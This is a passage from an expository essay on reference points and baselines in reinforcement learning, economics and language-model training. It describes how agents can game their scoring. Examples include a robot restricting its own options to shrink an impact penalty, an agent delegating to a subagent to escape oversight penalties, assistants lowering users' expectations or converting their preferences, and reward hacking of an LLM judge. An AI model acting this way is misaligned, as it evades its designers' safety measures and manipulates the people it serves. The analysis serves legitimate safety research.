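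The agent learns from *f*, but the designer judges it by the total of *r*. For each kind of world, Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with many aspiration levels, in 100 layouts. They then compared the best agent of each type.

The worlds were grids with walls, poison, traps and one square of food, which paid 1 point per step. In the simplest, a 7 × 7 grid, the agent could find the food and stay there for the rest of its 2,500 steps. In the second, reaching the food sent the agent to a random square, so it had to learn the way from everywhere. In the third, it could stay, but the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The fourth was like the second but on a 13 × 13 grid, where food was harder to find. These were the average totals of task reward:

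| World | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent starts again after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

An aspiration level doubled the agent's total in the second world and tripled it in the third. Expectation alone made little difference unless the food moved. Most of the benefit therefore came from a standard the designer had chosen well, and the baseline that adapted to experience helped mainly when added to that standard. Even where the food moved, adding expectation to aspiration gained only 177 points, and the standard deviation of totals between layouts was more than 500 for both types of agent.

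### Why dissatisfaction helps

Dubey and colleagues explain the effect of aspiration with a corridor of four squares that has food at the far end. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the agent gets −0.95 on every empty square. It lowers its estimate of each square it visits and prefers the next one, whose estimate is still at its initial 0, so it walks straight to the food. An agent with only the task reward gets 0 on every empty square and wanders at random.

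An aspiration level lowers every reward by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged. It helps an agent that is still searching for the food, but would not help one that already knew where the food was.

The expectation term is different because it does change what the agent values. Once the estimates have settled, they satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{(w_1+w_2+w_3)\,r - w_3\,\rho + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}{1+w_2}$$

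where *s′* is the next state and γ is the discount. Dividing by 1 + *w*₂ shrinks the discount along with everything else. With γ at 0.99 and *w*₂ at 1, the next state's value counts for 0.495 instead of 0.99. An agent that gets used to things in this way behaves like a short-sighted one.

A baseline that adapts is useful when good things don't last. In the corridor, an agent with only the task reward comes to value the food square at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Adding the aspiration level lowers that value to 5, and adding expectation as well lowers it to 1.04. When the food moved to the other end after 50 steps, the agent with only the task reward was still at the old square 50 steps later. The other two soon gave up on that square and found the food again.

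### The price in happiness

Dubey and colleagues treat *f* as the agent's happiness at each moment, which they admit is simplistic. By this measure, the agents that performed best tended to be moderately unhappy. The happiness of the agent with expectation alone got small boosts the first few times it found food and then stayed level. Psychologists call the human version of this the hedonic treadmill. When people's lives improve, they are happier for a while, but they soon get used to the improvement and want more.

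Some of this unhappiness comes from the measure itself, because subtracting an aspiration level lowers *f* at every step even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. The more informative results show what happens when the aspiration level is wrong.

If the baseline is too low, the agent is happy but does badly. With a baseline of −0.1, every empty square is worth 0.1, so the agent looks the most contented of all but will most likely never find the food.

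If the aspiration level is too high, every square looks terrible to the agent and it learns a poor policy. In the large grid, even an aspiration level of 0.001 eventually caused trouble. Dubey and colleagues studied this in a simplified version, in which eating always sent the agent back to where it had started. Each return lowered the value it assigned to the starting squares, until it began to avoid the food so it wouldn't be sent back. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one.

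Adding expectation removed this aversion. Once the agent expects the start to be bad, a reward of 0 there is better than expected, so the estimate doesn't fall much further. Adaptation can therefore protect an agent from despair as well as take away its satisfaction. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's lifetime worked equally well, and raised its average total from 132 to 145.

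Aspirations did not help when the options were nearly the same. In another experiment, agents chose repeatedly among ten slot machines, the best of which gave 1 point on average. When the others gave from −1 to 0.9, a fixed aspiration level raised the total from 4,384 to 4,649 points. When the others gave between 0.87 and 0.97, the totals were 4,792 without an aspiration level and 4,786 with one. In that case, the agent with aspirations was also much less happy throughout. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the "paradox of choice", in which having many similar options leaves people dissatisfied.

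The treadmill effect was clearest when the machines' payouts kept drifting. The best agent started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step, reaching 26.5 by step 5,000. It earned about 7 points per step, more than any other agent, but its happiness kept falling.

An agent can do well without being dissatisfied with what it has. It can explore because it doesn't know what else is available. Dubey and colleagues also tested a standard algorithm that has no aspiration level and favours options it has not tried often. With the more varied machines, it earned 4,876, more than any agent with aspirations. It did worse than those agents after a sudden change in payouts, which it was not designed for.

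### Expectations as the reference point

Economists have a related model of people. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give a person's utility two parts, one for what she gets and one for how it compares with a reference point:

$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + \mu\big(m(c) - m(r)\big)$$

Here *c* is what she gets, *r* is the reference point (not a reward, as it was above), and *m* is the ordinary value of each. The function μ (mu) turns the difference into a feeling of gain or loss, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Suppose that each point of gain adds 1 and each point of loss takes away 2. The three lots then have these utilities:

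| Lot she expected | Gets A | Gets B | Gets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | −14 |
| B | 14 | 6 | −6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 2 |

A woman who expected C and gets B is as well off as one who expected A and gets it. If she stays in B, she will come to expect it, and her utility will fall from 10 to 6, which is the ordinary value of B. The improvement-seeking agent, by contrast, scores 0 in any lot it is used to.

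Kőszegi and Rabin take the reference point to be what a person recently expected, which may differ from what she has. Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if she is richer than before. They also discuss taxi drivers who seem to aim for a certain income each day. A driver who usually makes $200 probably aims for about $200, and would aim for about $300 if she usually made that much.

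A baseline that adapts to experience does not have to make people restless. When nothing is uncertain and a person can settle on the best plan she will actually carry out, she chooses the option with the highest ordinary value, just as she would without a baseline. She gets what she expected, so she feels neither gain nor loss.

Uncertainty changes this. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 1 to a shopper, and the price is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. She will take the shoes if they are free, so she partly expects to own them, and going without them would feel like a loss. She therefore also buys them at 0.5, although paying feels like a loss compared with getting them free. Kőszegi and Rabin show that if she dislikes losses enough, she would be better off with no chance to buy the shoes. If gains have a weight of 1, this requires losses to count more than seven times as much. That weight on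 losses is extreme, but the example shows how a good opportunity can hurt someone by raising her expectations.

The model may also explain why contentment is difficult even for people who accept the facts. A person who learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get a long-awaited $100 will change her forecast at once, but she will still feel the loss because her reference point lags behind her beliefs. She can't avoid this by deciding to expect little, because the model requires her expectations to be accurate. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) later made utility also depend on recent changes in beliefs about the future, much as Rohin Shah ties impact to news.

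### A language model and its reference policy

Developers of language models also use a baseline that can move. After a model has learned to write from a large amount of text, they train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding the answers they want. Many also penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy, which is an earlier version of the same model. Training then maximizes

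$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the probability under the reference policy, and *r*(*y*) is the reward. The KL divergence is 0 when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, like λ in the earlier formula.

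The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

Now suppose the developers train the model to this optimum, make the result the new reference policy and train again. The second round multiplies the probabilities by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> once more, and after *n* rounds the policy is

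$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{n r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta/n)}$$

Resetting the reference for each of *n* rounds gives the same optimal policy as running one round with the original reference and a penalty of β/*n* instead of β.

For example, suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.10. That answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 1. The odds of the answer start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by *e*, or about 2.72:

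| Rounds | Probability of the rewarded answer | Penalty in that round | Penalty if measured from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

With the original reference, the best probability is 0.23 however long training continues. Going to 0.94 would bring a reward of 0.94 and a penalty of 1.96, which is worse than not training. With resets, the penalties over the five rounds add up to only 0.42, for the same reason that slow drift incurs little penalty under the previous-state baseline.

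The penalty only discourages change, so without a reward the model would stay where it was, with or without resets. When a reward favors movement in some direction, a fixed reference limits how far the model goes. Repeatedly updating the reference to match the model removes that limit, so a score that penalizes departure can then lead to as much movement as one that rewards improvement.

### Keeping, resetting or dropping the reference

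*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that developers who train models on human preferences almost always keep the initial fine-tuned model as the reference. *CFA* (2026) also keeps the starting model as the reference, so that a model training on one subject does not forget others.

A fixed reference can also hold back improvements that developers want. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a small reasoning model at NVIDIA and found that the penalty for departing from the reference could dominate the training signal, so the model barely changed. They reset the reference whenever progress stalled or test scores fell. When they simply extended the first stage of training, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and training recovered after a reset. By the end, the model had improved by 14.7 per cent on mathematics, 13.9 per cent on coding and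 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. But each reset also restarted the optimizer, the part of the software that adjusts the model, and some stages added new data or changed the rewards, so the gains can't be attributed to the new references alone.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) has a similar limitation. Performance fell substantially without resets and the KL penalty, but the experiment removed both together, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

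Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained small models to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often a separate scoring model preferred the result to a reference summary:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference reset |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
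| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a set of general instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models, slightly worse for the middle one, and worse for the largest, at 49.2 per cent against 52.8.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether resets merely have the same effect as lowering β. In the summary task, resets did better than any fixed value of β. They also did better than a schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the round number, although the formula gives both methods the same optimum in every round. The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, so it doesn't describe how the model changes along the way. They attribute the advantage of resets to keeping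 the model close to a region where the reward has already proved accurate during training.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason why the route matters. They construct a case in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six. With a fixed reference, the penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much. Training then raises the average reward but makes the best answer extremely rare, and recovering it takes an exponentially large number of steps. If the reference is reset regularly, the penalty can be strong, so each round changes the model only a little and the best answer stays within reach. The case shows that two methods with the same end point can differ enormously in how long they take, though it is artificial and the paper's full guarantee covers only a simplified kind of model.

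A reference can also move gradually. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a running average of the model's past versions as the reference. If each update keeps 99 per cent of the old average and takes 1 per cent from the current model, a model that changes at a steady rate stays about 100 updates ahead of its reference. This resembles a person slowly getting used to a new home. One model's score rose from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent on difficult mathematics problems, and another's from 29.7 to 45.8 per cent on questions that require web searches. But Zhang and Ba also changed how they calculated the penalty, so the moving reference may account for only part of these gains.

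Other developers drop the reference altogether, especially when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues found that this can work well. On school mathematics problems with a rule-based check, their smallest model got 52.1 per cent right when trained without a penalty and 44.2 per cent when trained with one. But when another language model judged the answers, a larger model trained without the penalty fell from solving 37.5 per cent of the problems to solving 1.9 per cent. With the penalty, it reached 55.5 per cent. In similar runs with the smaller model, the answers filled up with brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded.

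Methods without a reference policy can also protect against this. Ackermann and colleagues got 67.8 per cent with one that penalizes the model for settling where small changes to it would greatly change the reward. At such points, the model is often exploiting a mistake in the reward.

Whether the reference should move therefore depends partly on how much developers trust the reward. Suppose the answer that started at 0.10 in the worked example merely fools the judge. With a fixed reference, its probability stops at 0.23. With resets, it reaches 0.94 after five rounds. By the fifth round, the reference gives that answer with probability 0.86, so the penalty does little to discourage it.

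## The incentive to shape the baseline

In the last example, each round of training produced the reference for the next. The developers chose to reset the reference, so the model was not moving it to score better. But an agent that plans ahead may find that moving its own baseline is the easiest way to score well. Baseline shaping means acting to change the baseline, or the quantity designers measure from it, to score better.

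### Two ways to gain a point

A school might pay a tutor for each point a pupil gains between a September test and a June test. With ordinary teaching, the pupil would score 50 and then 60. A month of extra lessons would raise the June score to 65, adding 5 points to the gain. Telling the pupil to skip the last page in September would lower the first score to 40, adding 10 points to the gain with no work from the tutor.

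The same can happen with any objective of this form:

$$\text{score} = V(\text{outcome}) - V(\text{baseline})$$

If an action changes the value of the outcome by Δ<sub>o</sub> and the value of the baseline by Δ<sub>b</sub>, the score changes by Δ<sub>o</sub> − Δ<sub>b</sub>. Lowering the baseline by one point therefore increases the score as much as raising the outcome by one point. An action that lowers the baseline by 5 points and the outcome by 4 still gains the agent a point.

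Penalties for departure work slightly differently, because the agent gains by closing the gap and not by widening it in its favour. Take the three lots again, with A worth 10, B worth 6 and C worth 2:

| Where the agent ends up | Baseline | Reward for improvement | Penalty for distance | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
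| B | C | 4 | −4 | 0 |

An agent on its way to C can save 4 points under any of these rules, either by returning to B or by making C the baseline. Only the agent rewarded for improvement has a reason to lower the baseline further once the gap has closed.

### Baselines within the agent's reach

None of this matters if the agent can't affect the baseline, and the baselines differ a lot in this respect:

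| Baseline | Can the agent's actions change it? |
|---|---|
| Starting state | No, unless someone restarts the agent and so creates a new starting state |
| Inaction | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes, because each action changes what will follow if the agent does nothing next |
| Previous state | Yes, because it is wherever the agent has just been |
| Recent experience or expectations | Yes, usually gradually |
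| Reference policy | Only if developers reset it |

The car at the red light and the agent at the sluice gate had both changed a stepwise baseline in this way.

Even with the two fixed baselines, an agent might be able to tamper with the designers' record of the starting state or their prediction of the world without the agent's actions. If designers measure deviation by attainable utility, the agent can also lower its penalty by changing what it is able to do, without touching the baseline state.

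### The robot that blocks its own path

Stuart Armstrong showed this with a robot in a grid world. The robot earns a reward *r* the first time it stands on a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, which is worth *p* the first time. This *p* doesn't count toward the robot's reward, but the robot is penalized whenever a move changes how quickly it could reach the red button. With discount γ, the penalty for moving from *n* steps away to *m* steps away is *p*|γ<sup>*n*</sup> − γ<sup>*m*</sup>|.

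At the start, the red button is 7 steps away. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 steps of the red one, after which the distance grows to 7 again. A second route takes 46 steps and leads the robot up to 30 steps away from the red button before bringing it back to 7. On either route the robot pays once as the distance changes and again as it changes back:

$$\text{direct: } r\gamma^{8} - 2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7) \qquad \text{long: } r\gamma^{46} - 2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$$

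Armstrong then gives the robot a free extra action, which stops it from going south, toward the red button, for the next *n* turns (*n* > 30). The quickest way to reach the button is now to stand directly above it, wait for the block to end and take the last three steps, which takes *n* + 3 turns in all. The robot receives a penalty of *p*(γ<sup>7</sup> − γ<sup>*n*+3</sup>) for this loss of ability. After that, walking past the red button adds no penalty, since the robot would have to wait for the block to end wherever it stood.

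With a reward of 30 for the blue button, 10 for the red one, a discount of 0.8 and a block of 31 turns, the totals are:

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the direct route | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Take the long route | 0.0 | 4.2 | −4.2 |
| Block the way south, then take the direct route | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Without the block, the penalty would keep the robot at home. With it, the robot takes the very route that the penalty discouraged.

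How much the robot gains depends on the discount. At 0.99, it would lose 2.2 points with a block of 31 turns and only 0.8 by the direct route, so it would do better to leave itself free. With a block of 12 turns, just long enough to cover the walk, it would lose 0.7 points, only 0.1 less than by the direct route.

Armstrong calls the robot dynamically inconsistent because it would sacrifice points, up to 2.9 in this case, to restrict its own later choices. People restrict themselves too, but usually to keep from doing something they expect to be tempted to do, as when a smoker gives her cigarettes to a friend. The robot would never have walked south, but it gives up the option because its penalty depends on what it could do.

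The fixed baselines have the same problem. They compare the robot with one that stayed 7 steps from the red button, so coming closer brings a penalty. If the robot could make sure it always needed at least 7 turns to reach the button, it could walk any distance toward the button without a penalty.

Rohin Shah replied that the inconsistency comes from how Armstrong set up the example. The block sits outside the modelled environment but still affects the penalty. If designers include the block in that environment, the state has to record whether the robot can go south. The penalty is then an ordinary reward that depends on the state, and agents with such rewards are normally consistent over time. But the robot still scores better in states where it can't go south, which nobody intended.

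Armstrong reached a similar view in a follow-up. He traced the problem to the deviation measure, which is based on how well the agent could do if it chose the best actions. A measure based only on the state of the world would give the agent no reason to restrict itself, whichever baseline it used. He also noted that removing an action is nearly the same as moving to a state where the action has no effect. Designers therefore can't easily fix the problem by calculating the penalty as though the robot could still go south, because the robot might wedge a door shut instead, and the calculation would treat the wedged door as part of the world.

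### Leaving the work to a second agent

An agent could escape a stepwise penalty more thoroughly by delegating. The penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, so the agent could build a second agent to do the job and stay inactive from then on. The first agent would incur no further penalty, whatever damage the second caused.

The first agent still has to avoid a penalty during construction. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how it might. A robot assembles a second robot from parts lying nearby, attaching its legs last, and programs it to do nothing for its first two turns and whatever it likes after that. The auxiliary goal is again to press a red button. At every stage, the first robot can still walk to the button as quickly as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change and it gets no penalty. By the time the second robot moves,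 the first has stopped acting.

Victoria Krakovna thought this was a problem of delayed effects. Inaction rollouts, which predict what will follow if the agent stops, are meant to catch such effects, and she saw little point in studying a stepwise baseline without them. A rollout that begins when the second robot is complete includes everything that robot does afterwards. In the version she was discussing, the rollout failed to reveal the danger because only the first robot's press counted towards the auxiliary goal and the second robot never went near the red button. Building the second robot would bring a penalty if that robot did achieve some auxiliary goal. Designers could make this likely by choosing goals that nearly any activity would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before the building began.

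Armstrong objected that this would require a way to recognize a second agent, which he doubted anyone could define. Krakovna answered that designers only need to recognize the starting state. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. Penalizing the first agent for building a second only works if that penalty is larger than the one for doing the job directly. The first agent incurs no further penalty once it has built the second, and the second can control its effects very finely, so delegation may still be the way to get anything done with the smallest penalty.

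Krakovna agreed that an agent could benefit from delegating. Rollouts penalize an agent driving on a winding road for every turn of the wheel, since each turn prevents a crash. If the agent hands the driving to a second agent, the comparison happens only once, at the handover. She regarded this as a general fault in rollouts that still needed fixing.

Armstrong then proposed a program meant to defeat rollouts too. The second agent protects the first agent's prospects as long as the first behaves as the rollout predicts, and acts freely once it sees any other behavior. If the rollout predicts inaction, however, the first agent can't signal that the second is free by doing nothing. Armstrong suggested that it could signal with a tiny action that has almost no effect. Krakovna was not persuaded, because the second agent would still cause a penalty if it actually achieved an auxiliary goal.

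Armstrong's full argument partly supports each of them. Armstrong counts a press by either robot and accepts that, under inaction rollouts, the second robot never becomes completely free. It has to walk around the red button if the button is in its way. But it can stand right beside the button without any penalty, while the first robot would be penalized for standing there. Attainable utility is calculated as if the first robot starts pursuing the auxiliary goal, and that robot is still at home, as far from the button as before. The second robot's position counts only if the first can give it orders.

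Rollouts therefore restore a limit on what happens in the world but not the limit on power. *Subagents and impact measures*, a summary of the same series of posts, concludes that delegation lets an agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker. Relative reachability still works fairly well, because its purpose is to keep options open. Delegation weakens attainable utility more, because it undermines what Alex Turner thought was the measure's main use, stopping an AI from seeking power.

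In the extreme case, the second agent carries the first around in a box. The first never speaks, and the second has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. Together they act like the original agent with fewer restrictions. Like the robot that can't go south, the agent in the box has given up abilities it was not going to use, which lowers its penalty. No one has reported an AI system doing this. An agent would need to understand its own penalty in detail to do it, but a penalty on power matters most for agents that capable.

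### Waste gas in Russia

Companies have faced a similar incentive. Joint Implementation, a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, gave factories in industrialized countries credits for projects that cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The factories could sell these credits to buyers, who then had to cut less themselves. A factory earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, by which its emissions fell below a baseline, the level expected without the project.

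Two Russian sites, each with two plants, earned credits by burning waste gases. One was HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and the other was SF<sub>6</sub>, some of which is wasted when factories make it for electrical equipment. The treaty counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of SF<sub>6</sub> as 23,900. The plants would otherwise have released the gas, so the baseline rose with every extra tonne of waste they generated.

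According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, the plant at Perm generated waste SF<sub>6</sub> equal to 2 per cent of its useful SF<sub>6</sub> before it could earn credits, and 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010. At those rates, a plant that sells 1,000 tonnes a year would generate 20 or 169 tonnes of waste. If the plant burns all of it, no SF<sub>6</sub> reaches the air in either case, but it earns about 478,000 credits for burning 20 tonnes and about 4 million for burning 169.

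Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied the plants' records in 2015 and found that waste rose at all four. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that the original rules at three of the plants included safeguards against generating waste for credit. In June 2011 the projects there switched to rules without safeguards, backdated to January 2010. At the time of the switch, credits still sold for more than €10, and burning the gas cost far less. In the second quarter of 2011, waste jumped to levels the plants had never reported before, and it stayed high. Most of the rise came from more waste per tonne of product rather than from higher production. The project at the fourth plant never had safeguards.

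Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 per cent of the credits they earned without safeguards. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the plants earned 54 million credits in total. The surplus caused harm elsewhere because buyers could use it in place of real emissions cuts.

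The evidence about motive is circumstantial, and the company that runs the plants did not respond to requests for comment. But the change came at three plants just when the rules changed, and that timing is hard to explain any other way.

How much of the extra gas existed is less certain. Russia's national inventory recorded SF<sub>6</sub> emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2007. The two SF<sub>6</sub> projects later claimed to be preventing 93 to 199 tonnes a year. The fourth plant's project began only in 2011 and 2012 and claimed credits back to 2008, so its figures for the early years may partly reflect how it reported them. Kollmuss and colleagues also found periods in which plants reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated.

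An operator can sometimes also shape a baseline by changing what the scorekeeper believes happened before the project began. The original documents for two of the projects state that the sites were already burning some of their HFC-23 before the scheme began, which should have lowered the baseline. Revised documents from 2011 state that they had burned none. One auditing firm confirmed the first account and another confirmed the second.

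### Expecting less

An agent whose baseline is its own expectations might lower them on purpose. Whether this pays depends on how it does so. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the value of the agent's lot on day *t*. Each day the baseline *b<sub>t</sub>* moves a fraction α of the way towards that value, and the agent scores *x<sub>t</sub>* − *b<sub>t</sub>*. The day's score is then the day's movement in the baseline divided by α, and over *T* days the total is

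$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(x_t - b_t) = \frac{b_T - b_0}{\alpha}$$

The agent can't gain by making its situation worse for a while and then recovering. With α at 0.5, an agent that is used to B and spends a day in C scores −4. Back in B, it scores 2, then 1, then 0.5, and so on, which adds up to at most 4. If it had stayed in B, it would have scored 0 every day.

This protection disappears if the designer counts only gains. The bad day then subtracts nothing from the score and the recovery adds almost 4 points, so the agent has a reason to visit C repeatedly.

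It also disappears if the agent can lower the baseline without living through the loss. Suppose the agent in B overwrites its memory, or reads only pessimistic forecasts, until it expects C. Its baseline falls from 6 to 2, and it then scores 4, 2, 1 and so on, almost 8 points in all, for staying where it was. Kőszegi and Rabin's model excludes this by requiring expectations to be accurate, but an agent that can influence its own beliefs might not keep them accurate.

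The pleasure such an agent has learned to take in B depends on a mistake. It fades as the mistake wears off, and the agent then has to deceive itself again. Someone might still call the agent contented, but it benefits from predicting its future wrongly, whereas the ideal Stoic was calm partly because he foresaw what would happen to him.

### Changing what people want

An assistant can also influence someone else's baseline. A user who expects work of quality 8 and gets 6 is disappointed by 2 points. The assistant could improve the work, or it could convince the user beforehand that a 3 is normal for this sort of task, in which case the same work would exceed expectations by 3 points.

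*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem of systems whose actions affect the preferences, beliefs and moods that people use to judge them. In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. It ignores her original request, and she goes on eating badly but ends up truly satisfied.

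In their simplest example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates being shown them at −100 now, but would rate it at 100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. If the assistant is scored at each step by Bob's rating at the time, showing him the theories gives a total score of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. An assistant that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, who will approve afterwards but did not want this at the start.

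Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way switch between them. If some policy gets a higher average reward per step after the switch than any policy can get without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. Any reward it loses by changing the person is lost only once, while the higher average reward continues for as long as it runs.

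A shorter planning horizon would save Bob, but it doesn't help in every case. Clickbait pleases a reader now but makes her trust the system less later, so the most short-sighted system is the one that favors it. YouTube tried systems that look further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of language models on human ratings to scoring an assistant by people's final preferences. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so the model can gain by changing the rater's mind as well as by answering better. They suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information may partly result from this. An assistant scored by Bob's final preferences would convert him even if it acted only once, because the score ignores how he felt beforehand.

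### Putting the baseline out of reach

Somebody other than the agent can set the baseline. The Russian plants provide a rough test, since the surge at three of them came after the safeguards were gone. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a study of the Clean Development Mechanism, a sister scheme for developing countries, also found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

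Fixing a baseline can shift the incentive to shape it to the period used to set it. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that some plants in the sister scheme increased production of the refrigerant between 2001 and 2004, the years that set their baselines. The study also found that other projects received too few credits, and that the two errors may have cancelled out across the scheme. Even so, the plants that raised production gained from doing so. An AI system that is already running when its designers record the baseline could have the same opportunity.

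For AI, a baseline the agent can't influence also brings back older problems. The starting-state baseline leads to interference, and the inaction baseline leads to offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoids both because it is updated as events unfold, but those events include the agent's own actions, so the agent can influence it. A fixed baseline also doesn't stop a robot from restricting itself, because the restriction changes only what the designers measure.

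### Judging by present standards

When the baseline is a person's preferences, designers can judge later outcomes by the preferences the person has now. This removes the direct reward for changing the person's mind, because new opinions can't affect the score. If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, for example, the AI gets no direct reward for making him like them.

If the user starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will keep him one. If he loses interest, the assistant will win him back, because it is still scored against his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him for his preferences again from time to time may not help, since a man the assistant has kept a conspiracy theorist will ask to remain one. In their more ordinary example of a therapy chatbot, Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot encourages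 them, even though he would have come to question them.

Judging by present standards can even lead an assistant to change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. If he became one, he would hate it. An assistant that goes by his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would later score each step at −10 points. His change of heart is a side effect of the life the assistant is rewarded for giving him.

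Designers could instead treat one set of preferences as correct, such as those Derek would have if he were better informed. How well this works depends on how well they choose.

### Ignoring the path through the person

The assistant affected its score directly through the quality of its work and indirectly through the remarks that lowered its user's expectations. Designers can exclude the indirect effect by scoring the work against the expectations the user would have had without the assistant.

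In the earlier example, the user's untouched expectation is 8 and the work is worth 6, so the score is −2. Talking the user down to 3 leaves the score at −2, while improving the work to 7 raises it to −1. The assistant can therefore still gain by doing better work, but no longer by lowering expectations.

Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives of this kind, and mention that Farquhar and others used a similar one in 2022. With Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories at the start, the different ways of scoring lead to these results:

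| Preferences that set the score | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even with one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Those Bob would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone |
| All those Bob could come to have, none of which may fare worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone |

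Using the preferences Bob would have had avoids some lock-in, because people's preferences also change without an assistant. But this is another inaction baseline, applied to a person's mind, so designers have to estimate how someone would have developed without a system that person may use every day. The assistant also gets no credit for improving on that development. If the user's expectation of 8 was unrealistic and the assistant explained why, its score would stay at −2, just as if it had misled the user.

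An objective that ignores a path also doesn't stop the agent from acting along it. An assistant with no reason to change people's preferences may still change them as a side effect. Without an assistant, Derek would never have become a poet and would still have his ambition, so an assistant with this objective would push him into poetry too.

One could forbid the assistant from having any effect on how people's preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues tried this, and in most of their examples the only policy the rule allowed was to do nothing.

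Their own proposal, in the last row of the table, permits influence if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. A tutor or therapist could then change people for the better if no possible version of the person objected. In Bob's case, some version of him objects to every policy except inaction, so the assistant leaves him alone. The man he is now would object to getting any conspiracy theories, and the man he could become would object to getting fewer than inaction provides, which is none.

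## Whether the starting point deserves acceptance

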